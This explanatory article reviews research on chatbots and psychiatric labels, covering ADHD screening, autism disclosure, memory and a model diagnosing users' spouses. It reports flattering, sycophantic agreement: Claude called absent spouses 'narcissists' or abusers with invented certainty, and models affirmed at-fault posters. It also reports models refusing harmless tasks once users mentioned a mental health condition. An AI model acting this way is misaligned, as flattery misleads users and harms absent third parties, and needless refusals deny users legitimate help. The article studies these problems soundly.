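The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude, because Lin tested open models, many of them small, and had them score symptoms on a scale instead of chatting. The questionnaire is a screening tool, so a "wrong" rating is one that disagrees with a self-report. Larger models ranked people better but were no better at placing the threshold, which gives little reason to expect scale alone to remove the difference. The consumer chatbots in the ADHD experiment also differed in how often they overstated the diagnosis.

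### Gender and ADHD

A model might also treat the same symptoms differently depending on who reports them. ADHD is a useful test case because doctors have long missed it in women. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since superseded several times. They gave it sentences describing ADHD symptoms and asked it to match each one to "women", "men" or "basketball", the last of which was included to catch meaningless answers. In a second version, they replaced "women" and "men" with women's and men's first names.

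The two versions gave opposite results for inattention. GPT-4o assigned women 80.4% of the inattentive symptoms with the gender words but only 38.5% with names. In the Dutch clinical sample the researchers used for reference, women made up 59% of the adults with mainly inattentive ADHD. For sentences that combined inattention with hyperactivity, the women's share was 93.1% with gender words and 60.7% with names, compared with 61% in the clinical sample.

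Training against stereotypes may make models overcorrect when a prompt uses the word "women" but not when it uses names. The order of the options could also produce part of the reversal if models prefer whichever comes first, because the prompts always put "women" before "men" but put the man's name first in the other version. Order can't explain all of it, since GPT-4o still chose the woman's name most of the time for the combined symptoms, even though it came second.

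The main difficulty in applying this result to users is that GPT-4o had to guess a gender from a symptom, whereas a user supplies both and wants to know what the symptom means. A model that links inattention with women may or may not suggest ADHD to women more readily, so a woman who asks about her concentration can't use the result to predict whether the reply will favour that diagnosis. At most, the result suggests that writing "as a woman" and signing with a woman's name might have different effects, which would need testing in ordinary chats with current models.

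### Advice to users who say they are autistic

A user's psychiatric label can affect a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with diagnosis. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, Virginia Tech, 2026) is the largest test of this and concerns autism. The researchers asked six models for advice on everyday dilemmas with two options. In a typical one, the user is drained after a long day and has to choose between going out for drinks with colleagues and politely declining and resting.

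The researchers started from 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. They wrote a dilemma for each and had the models generate 120 variations. They gave every model each variation ten times with a sentence such as "I am autistic" and ten times without it. As a check, they also ran the dilemmas with users who claimed the stereotypical trait itself ("I am introverted") or its opposite. The models produced about 345,000 responses in all.

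Disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The largest and most consistent changes came in four kinds of dilemma. Adding up the published counts for all six models gives these shares:

| Advice | Autism not mentioned | Autism disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% |
| Stick with a favourite instead of trying something new | 42% | 82% |
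| Stay at home or stay single instead of pursuing romance | 34% | 46% |
| Let something go instead of confronting someone | 36% | 43% |

All six models were more likely to advise declining invitations when the user disclosed a diagnosis. The increase was largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 15.5% to about 74%, and smallest for DeepSeek-V3, from 34% to 61%. Disclosure made little difference to advice about telling the truth or tackling an intellectually hard task.

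It is harder to say whether this is bias or good personalization. The dilemmas are designed to have no correct answer, and an evening in a noisy bar may well be harder on an autistic person than on others. Ignoring the disclosure would also be odd, since people usually mention autism because they want the advice to reflect it. But "I am autistic" gives the model information about a group, which isn't enough to determine whether this user finds bars exhausting, or has been lonely for months and hoped for encouragement to go.

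Wohn and colleagues also showed examples to 11 autistic adults, whose reactions were divided. One appreciated cautious advice because being pushed into things could lead to burnout. Another was furious at a reply that discouraged asking someone out, and said of the models' approach, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody." Most would still tell a chatbot that they are autistic, but several preferred to describe particular traits or needs, which gives the model more useful information than the diagnosis does.

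The numbers come from tests that forced models to choose between two options in dilemmas largely written by models. Companies have since replaced the models tested. In a free-form reply, a model could weigh both options or ask how the user feels about the evening. The 39-point rise in advice to decline therefore measures how strongly the label influences a close decision, and the effect may be smaller in real conversations.

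The models in this experiment were told only that the user was autistic, not who had made the diagnosis. A person who adopted the label after a recent chat could type the same sentence as someone with a specialist's report, and would presumably get the same cautious advice.

### Whether memory carries a label into later chats

One of the autistic participants said they might disclose their autism only in a temporary chat, so that it wouldn't affect later replies. The concern is reasonable, because many chatbots now save short notes about the user when a conversation contains something that looks useful. In later chats, the system adds these notes to the text the model reads before replying. If a user once wondered whether they had ADHD, the system could save "has ADHD", and the model could read that note when the user asks for help with a quarrel months later.

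In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI says in its documentation that it shouldn't do so unless the user asks. The health category covers far more than psychiatric labels, and the researchers relied on GPT-4o to sort the entries. They judged that 84% of entries were grounded directly in what the user had said.

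An accurate note can still leave out the doubt that surrounded a label. If the chatbot suggested ADHD and the user never took up the idea, a good memory would record that. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested something similar with practical arrangements. In their scenarios, an assistant proposes, say, declining all future sales pitches. The user accepts in one version and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. No combination of model and memory system got both versions right in more than 23% of pairs. This is only an analogy for diagnoses, but in both cases the system has to remember who said something and whether the other side agreed.

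Once saved, a label may be hard to remove. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes how memory systems in use tend to keep earlier entries, and later chats about recipes or work wouldn't prompt a system to delete "has ADHD". Stored notes can also affect answers they aren't relevant to. In one example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user with a moody cat asks for help, and the model bases its answer partly on a stored remark that the user likes a house full of people. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading memories made answers less safe across seven domains, including mental health, though its main scores don't separate out stored diagnoses.

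*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) is the closest test of how models treat users whose condition they remember, though it simulated the memory. Models received harmless multi-step tasks alone, with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, or with that description plus "I have a mental health condition." Adding that sentence lowered the average task score of GPT-5.2 from 55.7% to 51.9% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 50.7% to 44.6%, while GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose. The effects were modest and not always statistically reliable, and the description of job and hobbies had lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by more than the sentence about mental health did.

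Memory may matter less than this suggests. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) examined AI mental health support and found in one comparison that 53 of 56 recommendations neither followed from the stored memories nor contradicted them. But that test would miss subtler effects. Advice to stay at home doesn't follow logically from "is autistic", yet the label made such advice much more common in the autism experiment.

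None of these studies follows a diagnostic label from one chat, through a real memory system, to the advice a user gets weeks later. Their separate findings make a lasting effect plausible, but its size is unknown. ChatGPT users can read their saved memories and delete any label they no longer want the model to use.

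## When a model diagnoses someone who is not in the conversation

People also ask chatbots about the minds of others, such as their husband, mother or manager. Models almost never diagnosed narcissism in patients who told their own life stories, but in real chats Claude has applied the word to users' partners.

Only some of the labels in these conversations are diagnoses. Narcissistic personality disorder is in the DSM, but "abuser" and "gaslighter" (someone who deliberately makes another person doubt their own memory or perception) are not in any diagnostic manual. Users and chatbots mix these labels freely, and a user can move from "he lied to me" to "he is a narcissist" within a few messages.

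### How these labels differ from self-labels

A chatbot can ask someone who suspects that they have ADHD about their sleep or their schooldays. If a woman suspects that her husband is a narcissist, she can report what he said and did, but she has to guess why. The chatbot can't ask him, so if he would describe the same events differently, the conversation won't show it.

A mistake also harms someone outside the conversation. A wrong self-label mainly affects the person who adopted it, and that person can take it to a psychiatrist or drop it. The husband may first hear of his label in an argument or a custody dispute. He can deny it, but people expect a narcissist or an abuser to deny it, so his denial may not help him.

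The label also gives the user a new role. If the model calls a woman's husband an abuser, she becomes a victim or a survivor, and she may reinterpret his past kindness as manipulation and her own doubts as a result of that manipulation. This can be accurate and a great relief if he is abusing her, but if both of them behave badly, it hides her share of the trouble.

Therapists who see only one partner face the same problem, and some tell clients that their partner has a personality disorder. But a therapist can revisit the client's account over several months, or suggest that the partner come to a session.

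### Spouses in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models do the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk:

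- reality distortion, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral verdicts over to the AI
- action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions or the wording of personal messages

Finally, the researchers grouped similar conversations into clusters and had a model summarise each one.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The 8% also includes people who had Claude write their messages to a date, so it doesn't measure how often Claude diagnosed partners.

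At least three of the clusters concern spouses. In one, rated moderate for reality distortion, Claude confirmed that users' spouses were abusive or manipulative, in conversations that ran from 15 to 100 or more exchanges. It used phrases such as "100% certain" and "textbook abuse", and it made confident claims about the spouses' motives and unchangeable personalities after hearing only one side. Users began by describing marital conflicts and came to call their spouses "monsters". Some planned how to leave or scripted a confrontation. When users expressed mixed feelings or added context, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimizing abuse. Since it took both their complaints and their doubts as evidence of abuse, users had no way to correct its view of their spouses.

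In another cluster, rated severe for value judgment distortion, users asked whether their husband or wife was a narcissist. Claude described the spouse's behaviour with words such as "gaslighting", "narcissism" and "DARVO" (deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender). Users reported that they had confronted their spouses, sent messages drafted by Claude word for word, or begun planning a separation. A third cluster, with the same rating, concerned affairs. Claude called spouses "narcissistic" or "emotionally dead" and treated the affairs as justified, without raising the betrayed spouses' point of view.

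Clusters for these two kinds of risk contained about 55 conversations on average, so each summary probably describes dozens of them. Sharma and colleagues warn that the summaries did not always match the transcripts perfectly. Across all cases of reality distortion, Claude agreed with something the user already believed more often than it made a diagnostic claim of its own.

### What "potential" harm does and does not establish

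The study mostly measures the *potential* for harm. The researchers compare this to the position of a patient, who depends on a doctor for information and treatment and so could be misled, whether or not the doctor misleads them. For the spouse clusters, the ratings are good evidence that Claude sometimes presented things it could not know as certain.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated these conversations from the same one-sided account that the chatbot had relied on, so they are not evidence that the spouses were innocent. The chatbot could tell both a woman whose husband beats her and a woman who exaggerates an ordinary quarrel that "this is definitely DV" (domestic violence), and both conversations could end up in the same cluster.

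A high rating doesn't show that the user's beliefs changed either. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message, and found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That argument is weaker for marriages, because the rater could also count true beliefs as distorted. A transcript is enough to rule out that a dead person is stalking the user, but not to establish whether a husband is manipulative.

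The ratings are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this measure treats "moderate" as close enough to "severe".

Newer figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of the roughly 4,500 about relationships. In one common form, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%), and they pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects.

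Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship scenarios based on these patterns. The new model's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. A developer can therefore reduce this behaviour considerably from one model to the next, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the new training contributed, because much else changed between the two models.

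### How agreement affects people in a conflict

Chat logs can't show what a user would have thought without the chatbot, so researchers need experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models sided with users. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

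The forum's members had also heard only one side, and most of them still saw the fault in the poster's own account, so a lack of information doesn't excuse the models' answers. A Reddit vote is a debatable standard, but the result held when the researchers used other human judgments. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the ratings differed between people who received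 agreement and people who received criticism.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

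The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly affected these two ratings. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the result.

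Participants rated the agreeing replies higher and were more inclined to use the same source again. Sharma and colleagues likewise found in feedback data from Claude that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They measured intentions right after the exchange and did not check whether anyone later made up with the other person.

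They also tested replies that agreed with the user's actions, not replies that diagnosed the other person. A diagnosis might have a stronger effect. Someone who thinks they hurt their partner has a reason to apologise, but if they are told that their partner is a narcissist, they may expect the partner to exploit the apology. This is a guess, which an experiment could test by adding a reply that diagnoses the other person.

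### What former spouses report

In 2025 the news site Futurism published Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, based on interviews with more than a dozen people who say chatbots played a key role in ending their long-term relationships. Nearly all were going through a divorce. Several said that their spouses had suddenly accused them of abuse, which they deny, after long, therapy-like sessions with ChatGPT. One woman said that when their marriage counsellor challenged her husband, he quoted ChatGPT in response and then refused to go back.

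Dupré also obtained a recording of two married women driving with their young children in the back seat. The driver tells ChatGPT her complaints aloud and asks it to respond as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT replies that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses unfair and emotionally harmful. Her wife had asked her not to fight in front of the children, and ChatGPT calls that request "avoidance through boundaries".

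The recording shows that a person can use a chatbot's psychological language against a partner sitting next to them, but neither it nor the interviews can show that the chatbot ended the marriage. Dupré chose people who already blamed a chatbot, so we can't tell from the article how many couples used one without harm or with some benefit. People whose marriages are failing probably seek more advice, which would link chatbots to divorce even if the advice had no effect. One of the husbands said that he and his wife had almost separated in 2023, before her ChatGPT use became a problem.

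The article is also one-sided, but in the opposite direction from the chatbot. It relies mainly on the people whom ChatGPT criticised, many of them in custody disputes, and includes little from the spouses who used it. Dupré acknowledges that some of these relationships may have been bad and that the advice to leave may have been sound.

### When someone needs the pattern named

Being less willing to apologise can sometimes help a person. A woman who apologises every time her partner hits her may be safer if she stops thinking the violence is her fault. People in abusive relationships often don't recognise the abuse, particularly when it consists of isolation, threats or control over money. A chatbot that answers every account of abuse with "there are two sides to every story" could help keep them in these relationships.

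Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, tested how readily models recognise such abuse. They selected 475 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum, each involving exactly two people, with an identifiable victim and perpetrator. They then changed the names, pronouns and other gender markers to make four versions of each story, one for each combination of male or female victim and perpetrator. Four models answered a questionnaire about every version, including whether it involved intimate partner violence, which was defined to cover psychological and economic harm as well as physical and sexual violence.

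| Share of stories in which the model found partner violence | GPT | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman describes a man | 16.2% | 19.7% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Man describes a woman | 12.2% | 16.4% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Woman describes a woman | 14.8% | 16.1% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Man describes a man | 17.1% | 19.9% | 35.5% | 36.3% |

The choice of model made a larger difference than gender. Among stories in which a woman describes a man, Llama found violence in about twice as many as GPT did. One chatbot could therefore tell a person that they are being abused when another would not. The models that rated depression similarly used different thresholds.

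The partners' genders also affected how often the models found violence. When the victim was a man, all four models found violence less often if his partner was a woman than if his partner was a man. When the victim was a woman, GPT and Grok also found violence less often if her partner was a woman, but Gemini and Llama found it more often. Gemini's published results for two women and for two men are identical in all ten categories, which may mean that one set was copied by mistake, so its figures for same-sex couples need checking.

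The study can't show which model was right, because no experts had judged which posts described partner violence. GPT may have missed many cases, or Llama may have labelled ordinary conflicts as violence. Prama and colleagues did not count "unclear" answers as finding violence, so a model's low rate may partly reflect caution. Making a chatbot more cautious about accusing absent partners would probably reduce false accusations but miss more victims, and nobody can estimate that trade-off from these figures.

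Missing a case of abuse can leave someone in danger, which is a reason for a chatbot to raise the possibility on fairly weak evidence, though not to declare it certain. The chatbot can tell someone that what they describe may be abuse, and how to reach a domestic violence service, without deciding what kind of person their partner is. An abusive partner can also pose as the victim and ask for a diagnosis of the person they control, so a chatbot that readily believes every account could endanger victims.

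### The Goldwater Rule

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about diagnosing people they have never met. In 1964, Fact magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*, 2,417 replied, and 1,189 of them called him unfit. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine.

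In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule. Under the rule, a psychiatrist who is asked about a public figure may share their knowledge of psychiatric issues in general, but may not offer a professional opinion about that person unless they have examined them and have proper authorization to speak.

The rule is narrower than people often assume. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017) shows that the association's ethics committee has repeatedly accepted opinions about people the psychiatrist never met. In 1983, for example, it approved of a psychiatrist's testimony about a defendant's competency, which was based on medical records alone. It also allowed a consultant to advise a religious organisation on whether people were competent to request an annulment, and a psychiatrist to judge for an insurer whether a suicide had resulted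 from illness. The committee said the rule was meant to protect public figures and the profession's reputation from psychiatric speculation.

The rule therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot discussing a user's husband, who is not a public figure, but the reasons behind it still apply. The chatbot has not examined him and he has not agreed to an assessment, so an opinion about him could be wrong and damaging. The accepted exceptions do little to justify giving an opinion, because the psychiatrist in the court case had medical records, while the chatbot has only one person's account of a conflict.

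The distinction between general knowledge and an opinion about one person is also useful for chatbots, which can explain what narcissistic personality disorder is without saying that the husband has it. But the comparison is limited, because a psychiatrist who declines to comment on a politician leaves no patient without help, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a violent partner may need an answer about their own situation.

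### Conduct and character

A chatbot can give the user a useful answer without a diagnosis if it talks about the other person's conduct instead of their character. Suppose a woman writes that her husband reads her messages, keeps her bank card and gets angry when she sees her sister. Without calling him a narcissist, the chatbot could tell her that monitoring someone's phone, withholding their money and cutting them off from family are forms of controlling behaviour, and that together they can amount to abuse.

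The statement about his conduct needs much less evidence than a diagnosis. It is correct if the events happened as she describes them, and the chatbot can state that condition. A diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder requires a lasting pattern across many parts of his life, most of which she may not see. It would also add little to her decision, because she needs her bank card back and may need a safe place to stay whether or not he has a disorder.

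Statements about conduct are also easier to correct. The husband may be able to rebut the claim that he took the card by showing that she lost it, but he can hardly prove that he isn't a narcissist. If the marriage is merely unhappy, he can also stop reading her messages, but calling him a narcissist suggests that he will never change.

The line between the two is not always clear. Accusing someone of "gaslighting" makes a claim about their intent as well as their conduct. Two people can sincerely remember an argument differently without either gaslighting the other. In the study by Prama and colleagues, Llama's judgments about intent were less stable than its judgments about violence. It found an intent to exert power and control in 39.9% of the stories about two women and 21.7% of the same stories about a man and a female partner, a drop of 18 points. Its rate for violence fell by about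 9 points.

A chatbot that avoids words for character should still consider the incidents together. Controlling behaviour is often recognisable only as a pattern, since one angry remark about a sister means little. A chatbot that commented on the phone, the bank card and the sister separately could miss the danger they pose together. "Coercive control" describes such a pattern of conduct, and a chatbot can use the term conditionally without claiming to know why the husband behaves as he does.

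## What adopting a label does to a person

Some people read that they might have ADHD and soon forget it. Others begin to describe themselves by the label and see their school years differently. Researchers have studied the effects of labels in people who attended an awareness workshop, judged invented cases, filled in surveys or argued about self-diagnosis on Reddit. None of these studies followed people who got their label from a chatbot, so we can only infer how the results apply to chatbot users. Ahuvia and Link write in *The Mental Illness Self-Labeling Model* that researchers have done little to test how even self-labels in general affect clinical outcomes.

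### Why a label feels right

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them what he said was their individual result. They all got the same text, which he had taken largely from an astrology book. It included claims that they tended to be self-critical and had abilities they weren't using. On average, the students rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call it the Barnum effect when people accept vague statements that fit almost everyone as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular.

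Psychiatric criteria are much stricter than a horoscope, but an informal description of ADHD often leaves out their conditions on duration and harm. "You can concentrate for hours on what interests you but can't start dull tasks" fits a great many people. Suppose it fits 95% of adults with ADHD and 70% of adults without it, and that 5% of adults have ADHD. The chance that someone who recognises themselves in it has ADHD is

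0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.0475 / 0.7125, or about 7%.

The person may feel that they have finally found the explanation, although the chance has risen only from 5% to 7%.

People may then remember things that seem to confirm the label. Someone who wonders whether they have ADHD will think of lost keys and late essays, but has no particular reason to think of the essays they handed in on time. *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* (Sandra and Inzlicht, 2026) cites experiments by Lebowitz and Ahn showing that information about a disorder can affect recall. In one, people took a sham genetic test for depression. Those who got a "positive" result reported more depressive symptoms from the previous two weeks than those who got a "negative" one. Since the results were made up, the two groups' actual symptoms during those weeks should have been similar.

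A user's trust in a chatbot also matters. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The participants wrote 92 diary entries and shared 75 chat transcripts over two weeks, then gave interviews. All 24 valued the convenience. Their trust came partly from familiarity, which grew as the replies became more personal. The chatbots used similar personalised, positive and persuasive language, which seemed to encourage trust and make it harder for people to remember that they were talking to a machine.

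These participants were frequent users and took no mental health medication, so the sample probably missed people who had tried a chatbot and disliked it. Volpato and colleagues also studied trust in general, not belief in a diagnosis. Still, their findings suggest why a label from a chatbot could be more convincing than the same label in an article. Unlike Forer's text, which only appeared to be about the individual student, a chatbot's reply mentions the user's own missed deadline and lost passport. But the step from those details to ADHD can be as generic as Forer's text.

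### A workshop that made healthy students wonder

The best experimental evidence on how people take up a label comes from *Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at the University of Toronto Scarborough. It tested whether information about ADHD leads healthy young adults to believe they have it, and whether a short lesson on the nocebo effect could prevent this. In the nocebo effect, negative expectations cause or worsen symptoms. For instance, a patient who has read a list of side effects may blame an ordinary headache on a new drug and then notice more headaches.

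The 215 participants were 18 to 25 years old, 77% of them women, and had no psychiatric diagnosis. They came in small groups, supposedly to evaluate health workshops, and each group got one of three versions:

- An ADHD workshop, with statistics, symptoms, "hidden signs" and a video in which a well-known advocate talked about her own diagnosis. At the end, participants wrote about whether they related to the symptoms and whether these might mean that they had ADHD.
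- The same ADHD material after a ten-minute lesson on the nocebo effect. In the writing exercise, participants also considered what else could explain their symptoms.
- A workshop on sleep and dreams, as a control.

Before the workshop, right after it and a week later, participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how many chose 3 or more.

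| Workshop | Before | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD (64 people) | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with nocebo lesson (73 people) | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep (78 people) | 29% | 27% | 30% |

Compared with the control group, the single half-hour ADHD workshop had a standardised effect of 0.80 right afterwards and still had one of 0.50 a week later. Sandra and colleagues call this an increase in "false self-diagnosis", but both words need some qualification.

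The median answer in the ADHD group rose from 1 to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant went from firmly rejecting the idea to being undecided. That is a real change of mind, but being undecided is still far from telling friends "I have ADHD".

The researchers didn't interview participants to rule out ADHD. They excluded anyone who scored 18 or more out of 24 on the six-question ASRS screen. The usual cut-off for risk is 14, so people who scored 14 to 17 could take part, and some of them may have had undiagnosed ADHD. If the workshop had mainly helped such people recognise their ADHD, those with higher initial scores should have changed their minds more, but the correlation between initial score and change was only −0.04.

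With the nocebo lesson, the effect was 0.45 right after the workshop and 0.16 after a week, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that the lesson eliminated false self-diagnosis, but it seems safer to conclude that it cut the effect by a half to two-thirds, because their additional analyses found larger effects after a week. The effect was 0.20 when they left out 12 participants who had become suspicious about the purpose of the study. It was 0.26 when they filled in missing data statistically, and the difference from the control group was then significant.

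The trial can't show which part of the lesson worked. It may have been the explanation of the nocebo effect, or just the request to think of other causes. A chatbot could make the same request, and Sandra and colleagues propose testing their method with chatbots.

### Less blame and less control

People who find a label for their troubles often describe relief. In *Self-Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Underhill and Foulkes, 2024), one Reddit user recalled fearing for years that something was wrong, until self-diagnosis brought some validation and a clinician later made a diagnosis. Labels from clinicians can have the same effect. A review by O'Connor and colleagues, summarised in *The experience of the self in Canadian youth living with anxiety*, found that a psychiatric diagnosis could bring children and adolescents understanding and make their difficulties legitimate to others, but could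 also lower their view of themselves and isolate them. Evidence of this kind shows that a label can bring relief, but not how often it does, or whether a good explanation without a diagnosis would have brought as much relief.

Believing that depression is a brain malfunction can relieve people of blame, but it can also take away their hope of change. An adolescent interviewed for *Blueprint for destigmatizing depression and increasing openness to treatment among adolescents* called depression a "chemical malfunction in your brain" that people can't control or change, and added that "there's nothing wrong with you—it just means you need help".

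Two experiments about strangers' problems show both sides of this. Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, used short descriptions of people who might or might not have a disorder. From five versions of differing severity for each disorder, they chose the one that earlier readers had placed closest to the middle when asked whether the person had a mental disorder. Half the participants read only the description. The other half first read a sentence saying that the person had a diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder.

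In the first study, 261 Americans each judged three cases: depression, bipolar disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. In the second, 684 Americans each judged one case of PTSD, obsessive-compulsive disorder or binge eating disorder. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Rating | Study 1: label | Study 1: no label | Study 2: label | Study 2: no label |
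|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to professional treatment | 4.13 | 3.81 | 4.05 | 3.91 |
| Deserves special allowances | 3.44 | 3.30* | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Empathy for the person | 3.43 | 3.15 | 3.30 | 3.26* |
| Problems will persist | 3.11 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 2.71* |
| Has control over the problems | – | – | 3.01 | 3.17 |
| Problems are central to identity | – | – | 3.10 | 3.05* |

Only the effect on treatment was significant in both studies. The first study's persistence scale also included questions about control. After Altmann and colleagues separated the two, the label reduced perceived control but had no clear effect on expected persistence. All the differences were small, and in the first study they came mostly from bipolar disorder. The researchers suspect that a label matters more when people know little about the disorder or would otherwise think the behaviour normal. If so, the effect could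 be weak for ADHD, which many people have heard of.

These participants were judging someone else, and the label came with the authority of a diagnosis. The experiments in *Label matters* separated the word "depression" from the information that a doctor had diagnosed it. In the first experiment, the word did more to convince readers that the person was depressed when it came with a medical diagnosis. A label from a chatbot may therefore draw less sympathy from other people than a psychiatrist's diagnosis would, and perhaps also less pessimism.

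The evidence on how labels affect people's views of themselves is correlational. In *Depression self-labeling in U.S. college students* (2024), Ahuvia, Schleider and colleagues surveyed 1,423 students, of whom 22.2% said they had depression. These students felt less control over their depression than students with equally severe symptoms who didn't label themselves, and were more prone to catastrophizing, or expecting the worst. They also used several helpful ways of coping less, such as making plans or looking at a problem differently.

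This fits the experimental result on perceived control, but a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. Students who feel helpless may be quicker to decide that they have depression. Adjusting for symptom severity doesn't rule this out, because two people with the same score can differ in how long they have been ill and what they have already tried.

### Whether a label leads people to seek help

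In the student survey, those who labelled themselves as depressed viewed medication more favourably than others with equally severe symptoms, but they did not view therapy more favourably. This partly supports the expectation that people with a name for their problem are more likely to see a doctor about it.

*Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* reports similar results from a national sample in Australia. Respondents read descriptions of people who were well or had only mild symptoms, and just under half applied the label "depression" to the person with mild depressive symptoms. Those who used the label were more likely to intend to speak to a health professional or take medication. They were no less inclined to help themselves, which counts against the worry that a label makes people passive.

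However, *Impact of alternative terminology for depression on help‐seeking intention*, a randomised online trial, found that the word "depression" made a condition seem more serious but found no other differences from a control group without the label. People who already believe in treatment may be more willing to use diagnostic words, which would explain why the surveys show a link and this trial doesn't.

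All these studies measured attitudes or intentions, and people who intend to see a doctor often don't. Sandra and colleagues did not ask their workshop participants about seeking help. Whether more help-seeking is good also depends on who seeks help. It may be the label's main benefit for a person with an untreated disorder, but someone whose mild distress would have passed may get treatment they don't need and make others wait longer.

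### Finding company and meeting suspicion

A label gives people a word they can search for to find others with similar troubles and learn how those people cope. Both self-labels and clinical diagnoses plausibly offer this benefit, but the evidence is mainly what people say in interviews and online. The same sources show that people who label themselves can also face hostility.

Underhill and Foulkes analysed 1,195 Reddit posts and comments about self-diagnosis by 813 people, written between July 2022 and June 2023. They left out comments that were only about ADHD, autism or physical illness, because they expected people to self-diagnose with those for different reasons. They grouped the comments into themes without counting how many people held each view.

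Most of these users wanted a clinician involved at some point. They accepted self-diagnosis as a temporary theory, and some thought people should say "I think I have" a disorder until a professional had confirmed it. A minority replied that psychiatrists only ask questions that people can ask themselves. That is partly true of the symptom list, but a good assessment also uses school reports and relatives' accounts.

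Users were harshest about teenagers on social media, whom they accused of mistaking ordinary sadness for illness or of inventing a disorder to seem interesting. Users with a clinical diagnosis complained that others no longer took them seriously, and that support forums had filled with people who didn't share their condition. The suspicion also affected people who needed help. One user had put off seeing a clinician for a long time because others kept insisting the user wasn't anxious.

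Threads about self-diagnosis attract people with strong opinions, and Reddit's anonymity makes it easy to be rude, so these comments don't show what most people think. They do show a stigma that differs from the traditional one, since the critics despise people for claiming an illness they may not have.

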